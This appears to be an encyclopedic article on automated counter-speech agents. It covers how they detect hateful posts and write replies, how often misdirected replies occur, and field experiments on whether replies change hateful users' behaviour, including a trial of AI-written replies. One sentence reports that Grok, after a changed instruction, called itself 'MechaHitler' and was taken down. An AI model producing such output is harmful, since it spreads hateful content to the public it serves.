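# Automated counter-speech agents and the ethics of using AI to argue with people at scale

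## What an automated counter-speech agent is and how it works

Counter-speech is speech that answers hateful or false speech to refute it, discourage it or limit its influence. For example, someone might reply to a racist comment with a correction, a joke or an appeal to decency. An automated counter-speech agent is software that does some or all of this work. It selects the posts or people to answer and writes the replies, with or without human approval of each one. The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its instructions.

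The doctrine of "more speech" goes back to 1927, when Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court wrote in *Whitney v. California* that, where there is time for discussion to expose a falsehood, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". In *Counterspeech*, a literature review for the Dangerous Speech Project, Buerger (2024) points out that neither Brandeis nor the platform executives who have since recommended this remedy gave evidence that it works.

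Volunteers supply less counter-speech than the doctrine requires. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger et al., 2026), an expert report for the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, cites a study in which only a quarter of the Germans who had seen hate speech online had also intervened. Good replies take time and skill to write, and steady exposure to abuse wears people down. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, produces a fluent reply in seconds. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues against handing public debate to machines but acknowledges that bots feel no fear or disgust and can work at a scale people cannot match.

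### What sets counter-speech apart

Hate speech has no binding legal definition. Obermaier and colleagues use the term for attacks on people because of their real or supposed membership in a social group, such as a religion, a race or a gender. Platforms and governments have mostly dealt with it by removing it. In the European Union, a platform must take down terrorist content within an hour of an official order, and it usually has to delete other plainly illegal posts once somebody reports them. Counter-speech leaves the post up and responds to it, so it can be used against the many hostile posts that break no law, which Obermaier and colleagues call "awful but lawful".

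Like counter-speech, a fact-check label leaves the post up, but the platform displays the label beside the post as a verdict. The best-known system is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note under the post once raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Unlike a label, counter-speech is a reply from an account, so the person who wrote the post can answer it.

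Counter-speech is harder to distinguish from propaganda. It replies to something somebody has posted, and propaganda need not, but a government account that replied to thousands of its critics would pass that test. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, a review of 100 papers, that some writers reserve the related word "counter-narrative" for deliberate strategic communication in politics, policy or war. The distinction ultimately depends on whether the speech being answered is hateful or false, and with an automated agent the deployer makes that judgement.

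### The people in the exchange and the strategies

The person the agent answers is the interlocutor. The person or group that the original post attacked is the target, and everyone else who reads the exchange is the audience, or the bystanders. A reply can help one of them without helping the others. For example, a message of support may comfort the target but leave the interlocutor unmoved. Buerger reports that most of the counterspeakers the Dangerous Speech Project interviewed were writing for the audience, because changing the mind of someone who posts hate is very difficult. #jagärhär ("I am here"), a Swedish group with thousands of members and offshoots in more than a dozen countries, also aims its work in Facebook threads at the audience, trying to shift what the general public considers normal.

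Suppose a post calls refugees parasites who live better than pensioners. A counter-speaker could reply with the actual benefit rates (facts), ask the author to imagine a refugee family reading the post (empathy), warn that employers read social media too (consequences), make fun of the claim (humor), or simply call it hateful (denunciation). Most researchers work from a list of strategies that Benesch and colleagues drew up in 2016 from counter-speech on Twitter. It also includes pointing out hypocrisy, seeking an emotional bond with the author, and answering with pictures or video. Later lists added hostile language, according to Chung and colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with the common requirement that counter-speech be non-aggressive, so whoever builds an agent has to decide whether an insult counts as a strategy or a fault.

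### Forms of automation

Systems differ most in who starts the exchange and who has the last word on the text.

Respond2Racism was a bot that ran on Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Tending to the Digital Commons* (Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch, 2025) describes how it looked for anti-Asian hashtags and answered the posts with a video that honoured Asian frontline workers and explained the effects of misinformation. It sent people who used hashtags supporting Asians tips on confronting hatred in person. The replies were scripted rather than written by a model, so the deployer knew every word in advance.

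Normsy.ai, from the nonprofit Civic Health Project, uses AI to draft replies for a person to approve. While the user scrolls through X, the software searches the platform for toxic posts, scores them, and shows the user a selection with several draft replies to each. The user decides whether to reply, picks a draft and edits it. CounterQuill, an assistant built by Ding, Ping and colleagues (2024), leaves even more to the user. It teaches people to write their own empathetic counter-speech and posts nothing for them.

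Some agents reply without human approval to people who did not ask for a reply. ToxicBot, a prototype from 2020, combined a hate-speech classifier with a bot designed to answer hateful comments automatically. It also had a separate chat window where people could discuss the matter with the bot. Its makers never tested it in live use.

In a summoned reply, an AI account answers in a public thread after a user tags it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, does this on X. In an opt-in dialogue, a person chooses to start a conversation with the AI, as people do with DebunkBot, a chatbot for discussing conspiracy theories.

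### What people ask Grok

X began letting users tag Grok in public posts on 7 March 2025. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, randomly sampled its replies from the following twelve weeks and matched each one to the post that prompted it, giving 169,137 prompt–reply pairs. A language model sorted the prompts by intent, and two research assistants labelled 500 of them as a check. Users asked for information in 36.6% of prompts, asked Grok to verify a claim in 17.8%, challenged a view or asked for arguments for one in 12.5%, and joked in 9.9%.

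*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which covers over a million posts, found that users treat Grok as an arbiter in political disputes. Yet Grok's replies got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer answers than those of people in the same threads. Four in five prompts were replies inside an existing thread, so people mostly tag Grok in response to something somebody else has posted, and 76.8% of users tagged it only once. The median answer arrived in under three minutes and drew 44 views and no likes, so although the replies are public, most reach a few dozen people at best.

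*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival bot on X, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which totalled about 22 million. Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) summarises a later version of the study, which used 188 posts and found almost no gap (57.9% against 59.3%). The low agreement among professionals also suggests that the posts themselves are contestable.

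Wack and Warren's own data make it unclear whether Grok does counter-speech at all. They collected 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. Among the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. In about half of these cases, therefore, Grok confirmed the post that the user had doubted, which is not counter-speech. The verdicts are Grok's, not the researchers', but when the researchers checked a sample with Perplexity's model, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones.

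Deployers can also change such a system quickly. In July 2025, Grok received a new standing instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within two days, according to Bethencourt and colleagues, it was calling itself "MechaHitler" and X had to take it down.

Researchers disagree about how Grok affects Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues see the two as complements. Only 4.9% of the 69,157 posts on which users had summoned Grok ever received a note, and the number of times users summoned Grok to a post did not predict whether the post would get a helpful note. When a post did get a helpful note, users had summoned Grok first in 85.7% of cases. Wack and Warren found a similar division of labour a year later. Grok answered in about a minute, while only 3.3% of the posts carried a displayed note, and the median displayed note came 7.3 hours after the first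 request to Grok. X's rules also prohibit displaying notes that confirm a post, so Community Notes offers no alternative to Grok for accurate posts that people doubt.

But an AI can draw volunteers away even if it handles different posts than they do. The news site Indicator reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short period from which to estimate a trend, and other changes at X could have caused the shortfall. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) lists Grok and AI programs that write notes among the threats to volunteer participation that are hard to quantify. Those programs have since spread quickly. They wrote about 11% of helpful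 notes in December 2025, and by May 2026 Indicator put their share of notes at about half.

### From detection to measurement

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik et al., 2023) describes a trial in Poland that shows every stage of a working agent. The researchers built an agent that replied to hate speech against Ukrainian refugees on X, and ran it from 24 August to 19 September 2023.

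The software's first step was to detect harmful posts. Four times a day, it fetched Polish posts from the previous four hours that matched a keyword query about refugees. A classifier, a program that sorts posts into harmful and harmless, then flagged the harmful ones. The researchers had begun its training data with 40 hateful posts found by hand. In six further rounds, the model scored a thousand new posts and the researchers added the most instructive ones, which brought the total to 632 posts, 211 of them hateful. During the trial, the agent fetched 61,507 posts and flagged 3,143.

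How far a flag can be trusted depends heavily on how rare hateful posts are. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts are hateful, a classifier that catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 9,000 hateful posts and 19,800 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not hateful | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

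An agent that answers every flagged post sends 28,800 replies, and 19,800 of them, about 69%, go to people who posted no hate. The classifier sorts 97.9% of all posts correctly, but innocent posts outnumber hateful ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on innocent posts produces more replies than a high success rate on hateful ones. In general, the share of misdirected replies is (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of posts that are hateful, *r* is the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of innocent posts that it wrongly flags.

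Catching more hate would hardly help, because even with *r* at 100%, two thirds of the replies would still go to the wrong people. To get misdirected replies down to one in ten, the deployer would have to cut *f* from 2% to about 0.1%. The deployer could also search where hate is more common. At a prevalence of 10%, the same classifier would misdirect only 17% of its replies. The 1% prevalence in the example is an assumption, but a reasonable one for many places. Obermaier and colleagues cite studies in which 8.6% to 10% of news comments were uncivil, with hate speech a smaller part of that. They put the figure for some social media as high as 25%.

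Published accuracy figures tend to hide how often classifiers flag innocent posts, because developers often test on collections with far more hate than a real feed. One system that Bethencourt and colleagues describe identifies hate speech up to 94% of the time "on well-balanced datasets". One of the two classifiers that Podolak and colleagues trained made no false flags in testing, on data in which a third of the posts were hateful. In the live trial, human reviewers found that 238 of the agent's 1,282 drafted replies, or 19%, answered a post that was not hateful. That figure would probably have been higher without the keyword query, which gave the classifier a stream with more hate than X as a whole. Classifiers also associate hate more often with comments in African American English than with comments in standard American English, so innocent people who write in African American English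 run a higher risk of a rebuke. They miss sarcasm and deliberate misspellings too, which lets practised haters escape detection.

The next step is to choose whom to answer. The Polish team randomly assigned half of the flagged posts to a group that would get a reply and the other half to a control group, so that they could compare the two. A deployer outside an experiment has to weigh how far a post has spread, how old it is and who wrote it.

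The agent wrote replies using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's instructions. The documents came from a collection of 23 articles that the researchers had verified. For each flagged post, the software converted the post and the articles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then found the three closest articles. It gave GPT-4 the text and links of those articles, a description of the situation in Ukraine and two examples of good replies. The researchers instructed the model to reply as a Polish Twitter user with humanitarian values, in no more than 200 characters. Each reply cost about five US cents, so 100,000 replies would cost about $4,800.

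A person then had 45 minutes to approve or reject the draft. Reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 drafts, almost a third, most often because the detector had wrongly flagged the original post. The other rejected drafts were off-topic, controversial or of very low quality, or contained invented facts. The team posted 753 replies through a bot account and left 729 comparable posts unanswered. Human approval catches the detector's mistakes, but it also limits the number of replies. Together, the four reviewers handled about 47 drafts a day over 27 days. At a minute each, the 28,800 drafts in the worked example would take 480 hours to read, so a deployer who wants to cover a million posts every day will be tempted to skip human approval.

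Podolak and colleagues divided the likes that a hateful post gained over about six days by the views it gained, and compared posts with and without a reply from the agent. The result depends on the minimum number of new views a post needed to be included. Among original posts with at least ten new views, the ratio was 23% lower where the agent had replied. With a minimum of a hundred, the difference shrank to 8%, which chance could easily explain. Likes per view also do not measure what anyone came to believe.

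### Training and scoring the generator

*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) describes four ways to build the component that writes replies. The simplest is to prompt a general-purpose model with the hateful post and ask for a reply. Another is to have the model write several replies and use classifiers to choose one that is relevant and differs from the others. Fine-tuning trains the model further on pairs of hateful posts and human replies, so that its output resembles what people wrote. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for the results of its replies rather than for resembling human ones. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) describes a version by Hong and colleagues that favours replies that lead to civil conversation. With any of the four methods, safety training may make the model refuse to engage with hateful text.

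The deployer can also set the strategy in the prompt, and can switch an agent from empathy to denunciation by changing a few words. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) uses a prompt that defines counter-speech, names the strategy to use and, in one variant, adds examples, each with a hateful comment, a strategy and a reply.

According to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), most generators work mainly from the toxic message and use little information about the person who wrote it or the conversation around it. Adding context does not always help. In an experiment on X, AI-written replies tailored to the post did worse than stock replies.

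Researchers mostly evaluate generators on the text of their replies alone. Software can measure how closely a reply matches a human-written one, or rate its politeness and toxicity, and human annotators or a second language model can rate how relevant and convincing it is. One tool for steering generators made replies 15% more polite and 10% richer in emotion, and cut offensive content by 6%. Such scores help a developer choose between two models, but a generator can improve on all of them without any interlocutor, bystander or target being better off.

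The largest review of this research, *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covers 74 technical studies. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text.) Close to half of the studies reused an existing dataset, and 66% of those used some version of CONAN, a family of collections that pair hate speech with replies. Staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had helped to write or edit the main CONAN collections, the first of which dates from 2019. Later researchers applied newer methods to the same material but seldom consulted the people who face the abuse or answer it for a living. In 26 of the studies, the annotators or evaluators were the researchers themselves or other academics. Several papers called such people "experts", the word others used for NGO staff. About 43% of the studies did not identify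 the group that the hate speech attacked.

This is good evidence that research has drifted away from affected communities, though a team that reuses CONAN still benefits from some of the NGO workers' judgement, secondhand and several years old. Commercial models may also have been trained on the old datasets, so a good score could reflect memorization. Dinkar and colleagues call this concern speculative.

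Alongside the review, the researchers spent close to two years on a case study with five British NGOs that work on online gender-based violence, among them Glitch, which concentrates on abuse of Black women, and Scottish Women's Aid. In focus groups, they showed participants real posts, mainly from X, and asked how best to respond. Before discussing any wording, participants wanted to know when the post went up, how many people had seen and shared it, how many followers its author had, and whether the author seemed to know the target. Their strategy depended on the answers. Two of the groups would use sarcasm or shaming against someone with a large following, but a gentler tone with a young person at risk of radicalisation who had posted the same words. An old post might be better left alone, because a reply draws fresh attention to it. Some charities have strict policies against engaging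 the perpetrator at all.

The datasets in the review don't record any of these circumstances, or whether a reply was for the perpetrator, the target or the bystanders, so a model trained on them cannot learn the distinctions that the NGOs cared about most. It is not yet known whether an agent that did learn them would work better. Dinkar and colleagues did not test this, and their partners all deal with one kind of abuse. The drift is also partly due to the money and contacts that such partnerships require. One of the reviewed teams explained that it used crowdworkers because it had no direct access to NGO staff.

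## What replies do to the person who is answered

Researchers test whether a reply changes the person who gets it by running field experiments, which are randomised trials on people in their ordinary setting. They find users who have just posted something hateful, randomly choose which of them get a reply, and compare what the two groups do afterwards. The unanswered control group matters because many people delete a post or calm down without any prompting.

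### What it means for a reply to work

A person who receives a reply might delete the post, post less hate in the following weeks, write in a softer tone, or stop believing what the post expressed. Researchers can observe the first three changes directly, but they would have to ask people about their beliefs, which none of the field experiments below measured.

One of these outcomes can occur without the others. Someone who learns that his employer might read his posts has a reason to delete one, but no new reason to think better of the people he insulted. He could also continue under another name, where no researcher will see him. A user who stops using slurs and starts arguing politely for the deportation of a minority will probably get a better score from software that rates toxicity, even though he is just as hateful as before. A person who posts less about everything will also post less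 hate.

Two statistical terms come up throughout. A standard deviation (SD) measures how much people in a sample differ on some outcome, and most researchers call an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD small. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the reply had no effect. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05.

### Experiments with prewritten replies

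In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) tested whether the effect of a rebuke depends on who sends it. In August and September 2015, he searched Twitter for users who had aimed an anti-black slur at someone else and who regularly used offensive language. He kept 242 people, all of them white men or users whose profiles gave no clue to their identity. Everyone outside the control group got the same single reply, which reminded them that such language hurts real people. Only the accounts that sent it differed. Munger gave them cartoon portraits and names that suggested either a white or a black man. He bought followers for some accounts to bring them to between 500 and 550, and left the others with ten at most.

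Only the white accounts with many followers had a clear effect. In the week after the reply, the roughly 50 users who got a reply from one of these accounts used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. Averaged over a month, the gap was 0.11, and after two months Munger could no longer detect it. Counting other anti-black terms as well barely changed the results, so these users had not simply switched words. Among the 84 users who showed a name or a photo, no type of reply reduced use of the slur, and it rose by 0.28 a day after a reply from a black account with few followers. But these users were split into five groups of about 17, which is too few to support firm conclusions.

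The speaker's authority also mattered on Arabic-language Twitter. Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, studied 957 users who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. An account named Mohammed Ahmed sent each treated user one of five messages. One rebuked the user without appealing to identity, and the other four appealed to a shared Arab or a shared Muslim identity, with or without an endorsement from elite figures.

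Only the endorsed appeal to shared religion reduced the slurs. Users who received it posted on average 0.95 fewer anti-Shia tweets than the control group on the first day and 6.4 fewer between days 15 and 30. A few prolific accounts probably explain much of the later drop, because in the equivalent period before the experiment the median user had posted one such tweet and the mean was 4.9. The estimated drop was about as large among users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, but there were fewer than 200 of them, and Siegel and Badaan could not distinguish the drop from chance.

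In both experiments, the researchers wrote the messages in advance and picked the recipients. Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues tested something closer to an automated agent in *Artificial intelligence against hate* (2021). Their bot monitored two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, for about six months. When it detected a personal attack, it assembled a reply from prewritten fragments and posted it three to six minutes later. Some replies expressed disapproval, some recalled general standards of respect, and some asked for empathy with the person under attack. The account passed as an ordinary male user. The researchers had bought it with a posting history, and one of them chatted from it every day about topics such as octopuses and jazz.

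The researchers measured what share of each user's comments were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after the replies. The share fell from 2.3% to 1.7% after replies expressing disapproval, from 2.1% to 1.4% after reminders of standards, and from 2.5% to 2.0% after appeals to empathy. Among 437 control users, it stayed at about 2%. For the 454 users who got replies, the drop amounts to one fewer personal attack in every 140 to 200 comments.

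Some of that fall would probably have happened without the replies. The bot answered people who had just attacked somebody, and people caught at an angry moment tend to be calmer later even if nobody answers them. The researchers did not assign the replies at random. They drew the control users from other forums and gave each a random date to divide "before" from "after", so the controls were not picked at an angry moment. A separate comparison of r/MensRights with similar forums offers some reassurance, because its result was in the same direction.

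In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) kept the speaker constant and varied the message. Between November 2020 and January 2021, they studied 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist tweets. Six neutral-looking accounts, run by people and with about 100 followers each, replied once within 24 hours. An empathy message might read "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". A warning might read "Hey, remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too". The third type of reply was a funny animal picture with a caption asking the user to stop tweeting.

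Replies that appealed to empathy raised the share of users who deleted the original tweet by 8.4 percentage points, or 0.2 SD (p = 0.009). They also cut xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks by 1.3 per user, or 0.1 SD (p = 0.056). Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised these p-values to 0.053 and 0.112. Users in the empathy group also posted about 92 fewer tweets of all kinds, and the proportion of their tweets that was xenophobic did not change significantly, so they may have posted fewer xenophobic tweets only because they tweeted less. Warnings and animal pictures had no consistent effect.

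Part of the same team ran a larger experiment a year later, on 2,102 users who were probably in the United States. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting someone to see the other side. One message asked the user to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked. Another asked the user to remember the last time someone had attacked them on Twitter. In the third, the sender mentioned a friend or colleague from the group who was hurt by such tweets. A fourth message simply expressed disapproval.

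Over four weeks, 5.1% of the control group deleted the tweet, compared with 6.6% of those who got a disapproving reply and 8.7% of those who got one of the perspective messages. The difference between the perspective and control groups was significant (p = 0.003, or 0.012 after correction) and amounts to one additional deletion for every 28 replies. The three perspective messages did about equally well. Xenophobic tweets later made up 0.3% of what people who got a perspective message posted and 0.6% of what the control group posted, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.178).

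The replies to the counter-speech showed few signs that users had changed their minds. Of 418 replies, 13 were apologetic, 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the hostile message or attacked the account that had sent the counter-speech. Gennaro and colleagues point out that a user may stop expressing hostility because it no longer earns approval, while privately holding the same views.

### The trial of AI-written replies

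The messages in these experiments were stock texts with small variations. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested whether a language model could do better by tailoring each reply to the post. Between 7 June and 26 July 2024, they searched X for hateful posts by keyword, checked the results by hand, and randomly assigned the people who had written them to five groups. A control group got no reply. Two groups got stock replies, which the researchers picked at random from five versions; one group got appeals to empathy and the other got warnings about consequences. The last two groups got the same two types of reply, but written for each post by Llama-3 70B, which was one of the best openly available models at the time and is far behind today's.

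The researchers prompted the model to consider why the post was harmful and then reply in 30 to 40 words without being confrontational. They checked the tone of every reply and sent it from accounts with unisex English names that otherwise posted about things like sunsets. Each user got one reply. The researchers followed the users for two weeks and analysed 2,664 of them, leaving out those who had been suspended by X, had changed their privacy settings or had opted out.

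They measured whether the user deleted the post, how many hateful posts a classifier found among up to 100 of the user's posts from the following two weeks, and how much the average toxicity of the user's posts had changed from the two weeks before. They used Google's Perspective API to score toxicity. The group averages were as follows.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts afterwards | Change in toxicity |
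|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Stock empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Stock warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| AI warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Bär and colleagues then estimated the differences between groups with a regression that took account of each user's earlier hateful posts, earlier toxicity, number of followers and similar traits. They reported p-values for these differences:

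| Comparison | Outcome | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI empathy and no reply | Deletion | −2.89 points | 0.0345 |
| Stock empathy and no reply | Deletion | −2.62 points | 0.055 |
| Stock warning and no reply | Deletion | +0.83 points | 0.608 |
| Stock warning and no reply | Hateful posts | −1.03 | 0.022 |
| AI warning and stock warning | Hateful posts | +0.84 | 0.032 |
| AI empathy and stock empathy | Toxicity | +2.80 points | 0.048 |

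None of the replies significantly changed toxicity compared with the control group, and AI replies and stock replies did not differ significantly in their effect on deletion. Bär and colleagues concluded that AI-written counter-speech is ineffective and may even backfire.

### Did the AI replies backfire?

The trial compared four kinds of reply with the control group on three outcomes, making twelve comparisons. If no reply had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 in 46% of such trials. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.004. The smallest p-value in the trial is 0.022, so none of the reported effects meets that threshold. Adding the six comparisons between AI and stock replies lowers the threshold to about 0.003.

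Bonferroni is a strict correction, especially when outcomes overlap. Four of the eighteen comparisons had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. But two of those four depend on the same group, the users who got stock warnings. If those users happened to post little hate that fortnight, stock warnings would look helpful and AI warnings would look harmful by comparison. The averages fit this explanation, because users who got an AI warning averaged 9.16 hateful posts, practically the same as the control group's 9.07.

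The evidence against AI empathy is inconsistent too. Its recipients deleted fewer posts and became more toxic than the control group, yet they published fewer hateful posts. Stock empathy reduced deletions by almost as much as AI empathy, so if the replies did have a negative effect, it probably came from the appeal to empathy rather than from AI authorship. The toxicity measure also looks unstable. The raw averages for AI and stock empathy differ by 6.75 points, but the difference falls to 2.80 in the regression, a large change for an experiment whose groups should have been alike at the start.

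In a separate analysis, users who pay for X Premium, a subscription that gives their posts more reach, posted more hate (p = 0.012) and became more toxic (p = 0.024) than other users did when they received empathetic AI replies. However, these additional comparisons increase the chance of a false positive, and in the same analysis the difference between AI and stock warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107).

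The trial gives much better evidence that AI empathy did not help. Even the interval adjusted for twelve comparisons runs from about 6.8 points fewer deletions to 1.0 point more. That rules out gains as large as the 8.4 points in Hangartner and colleagues' experiment, or the 3.6 points from perspective messages a year later. A deployer could therefore reasonably conclude that short empathetic replies from a 2024 model were not worth sending on X, without believing that they made anybody more hateful.

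Applying the stricter threshold only to the trial with the unwelcome result would be unfair. Hangartner and colleagues tested three messages on six outcomes, which puts the threshold at about 0.003, and their lowest p-value, 0.009, misses it. A joint test of whether empathy had any effect across four of the outcomes gave p = 0.017, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Siegel and Badaan's experiment tested five messages over four periods, which puts the threshold at 0.0025, and the endorsed religious message meets it in three of those periods.

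### Why the trials disagree about empathy

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. With 95% margins of error, the effect of empathy on deletion was between about 2 and 15 percentage points in the 2021 experiment by Hangartner and colleagues. The effect was between 1 and 6 points for the perspective messages, and between −5 and 0 points for stock empathy in the 2024 trial. Luck may still have inflated the 2021 result, because researchers who test many outcomes tend to emphasise the largest effect. The follow-up by part of the same team found an effect less than half as large.

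Bär and colleagues think that changes at X may be responsible. Elon Musk bought the platform in October 2022, after the earlier experiments had ended, and loosened its moderation. Hate speech then rose by 50%, according to one estimate. Users who expect no penalty for abuse would have less reason to listen. If that were the explanation, though, warnings about consequences should have weakened the most, and stock warnings were the only replies in the 2024 trial with a significant benefit. Users had also not become less willing to delete posts in general. In the 2024 control group, 7.1% did so within two weeks, compared with 5.1% within four weeks in the control group of Gennaro and colleagues. The two teams selected users differently, so this comparison is rough.

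The wording of the messages is a more promising explanation. The earlier empathy messages were short, named the group under attack and described how its members feel. The stock messages of 2024 named no group and sounded preachy, with lines such as "Let's choose to heal". The AI replies addressed the particular post but often corrected its author. One user who had complained about Muslims received a reply that it was unfair to generalise about a whole community. An experiment that varied only these features could settle the matter, but nobody seems to have run one.

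The AI and stock warnings in the trial also differed in content. The stock warnings were mainly about the user's own interests, such as jobs, family and the permanence of anything online. Much of each AI warning, which ran to 30 to 40 words, was about the harm to the group, with an added clause about the user's reputation. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of content from those of tailoring and authorship.

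Some of the posts were poorly suited to an empathetic reply. The keywords included "nazi", "terror" and "parasite", and Bär and colleagues' examples include posts calling Joe Biden a Nazi and the investor Bill Ackman a parasite. Appealing to the feelings of a vulnerable group makes little sense as an answer to insults against powerful individuals. In the Ackman case, the AI warned of "potential legal repercussions", which the user had little reason to believe. The team also left out posts that were replies to other users, while the earlier experiments excluded only retweets. Someone who has insulted another user directly may respond to empathy differently from someone who was addressing nobody in particular.

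The identity of the accounts probably explains less. Munger's results suggest that it can matter a great deal, but Bär and colleagues modelled their accounts on those of Hangartner and colleagues. Bär and colleagues also suggest that users may have recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them. They did not measure whether anybody noticed, and this could not explain why the stock empathetic replies, which people had written, also did poorly.

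The two trials' results on warnings hardly conflict. Hangartner and colleagues found no significant effect, but their estimates of hateful tweets had a standard error of about 0.7 tweets per user, so they would probably have missed a reduction of one tweet per user. The stock warnings used in 2024 and the warnings used in 2020 may both have worked a little.

### Trials since 2024

Later trials have moved beyond the single reply. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities and invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with an AI chatbot. The experiment covered 893 users. Many participants engaged in good faith, and some expressed remorse or a wish to change, but their toxic behaviour over the following month did not differ significantly from that of a control group. Their remorse may have been sincere but not enough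 to change how they behaved when they returned to the same forum and the same arguments. A trial of this size could also have missed a small improvement.

Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues describe a trial in *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine* that uses a team of AI agents instead of a single prompt. The agents repeatedly revise the instructions for writing replies to make the replies more persuasive, more emotionally engaging and easier to share. The system looks for pro-Russian posts in English on X in near real time and answers a random selection of them. The trial was still running when the researchers described it. It tracks the likes, reposts and views of the original posts, so even a clear success would not show whether the people who wrote them had changed their behaviour or their minds.

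So far, the evidence on whether replies make people leave a hateful community is observational rather than experimental. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) examined people whose first comment in one of 104 hateful Reddit forums contained hate speech. It compared 16,513 sets of three similar newcomers, of whom one had received counter-speech, one some other reply and one no reply. Those who received counter-speech were less likely to keep posting in the forum, while those who received replies containing hate speech were more likely to do so.

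The researchers' conclusions about tone changed between versions of the study. According to *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024), an article from the University of Southern California's engineering school, polite counter-speech had little or no effect, and hostile counter-speech made users about 10% more likely to leave. In the 2026 version, Hickey and colleagues found no link between a reply's toxicity and whether the newcomer stayed, but toxic replies did provoke more hostility in the same discussion. Observational results can shift because people choose whom to answer and how. The same caution applies to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter. Simple opinions without insults preceded the least hate, but such opinions may be more common in discussions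 that are already calm.

Most of these experiments were probably too small to detect the effects they were looking for. Bär and colleagues doubt that their trial lacked statistical power because it had far more users than earlier ones, but those were small. For comparison, *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* reports a trial with 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had previously engaged with ethnic hate speech. Over 20 weeks, randomly selected users received videos in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged better behaviour. Hate content fell by 2.5% to 5.5% during the campaign.

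A single stock warning from a stranger in 2024 apparently achieved an 11% reduction, about twice the best figure for the 20-week campaign. The settings differ, but an effect this large is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. Bär and colleagues would have needed roughly 4,000 users in each group, instead of 530, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% reduction in hateful posts.

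## What replies do to the people who read them

Most volunteers write mainly for the audience, so weak results with the person they answer would not surprise them. That person has committed himself in public, whereas the readers outnumber him and many have no settled view. Alkiviadou, in *We Don't Need to Silence Speech to Counter Hate*, gives a common name for these readers, the "movable middle". According to *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger, 2025), counter-speech groups hope to keep bystanders from joining in, teach them to recognise propaganda, and show them by example how to object.

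Readers also learn what is normal from a thread. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve of). A racist comment with forty likes and no objection is evidence about both. Garland, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online*, compare such threads to bullying, where bullies look for an approving crowd and witnesses look at one another before deciding whether to step in. On this theory, a reply can work without changing anyone's mind about refugees or Muslims, because a reader who already disliked the comment learns that someone else did too and may then object as well.

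### Blocking what a remark takes for granted

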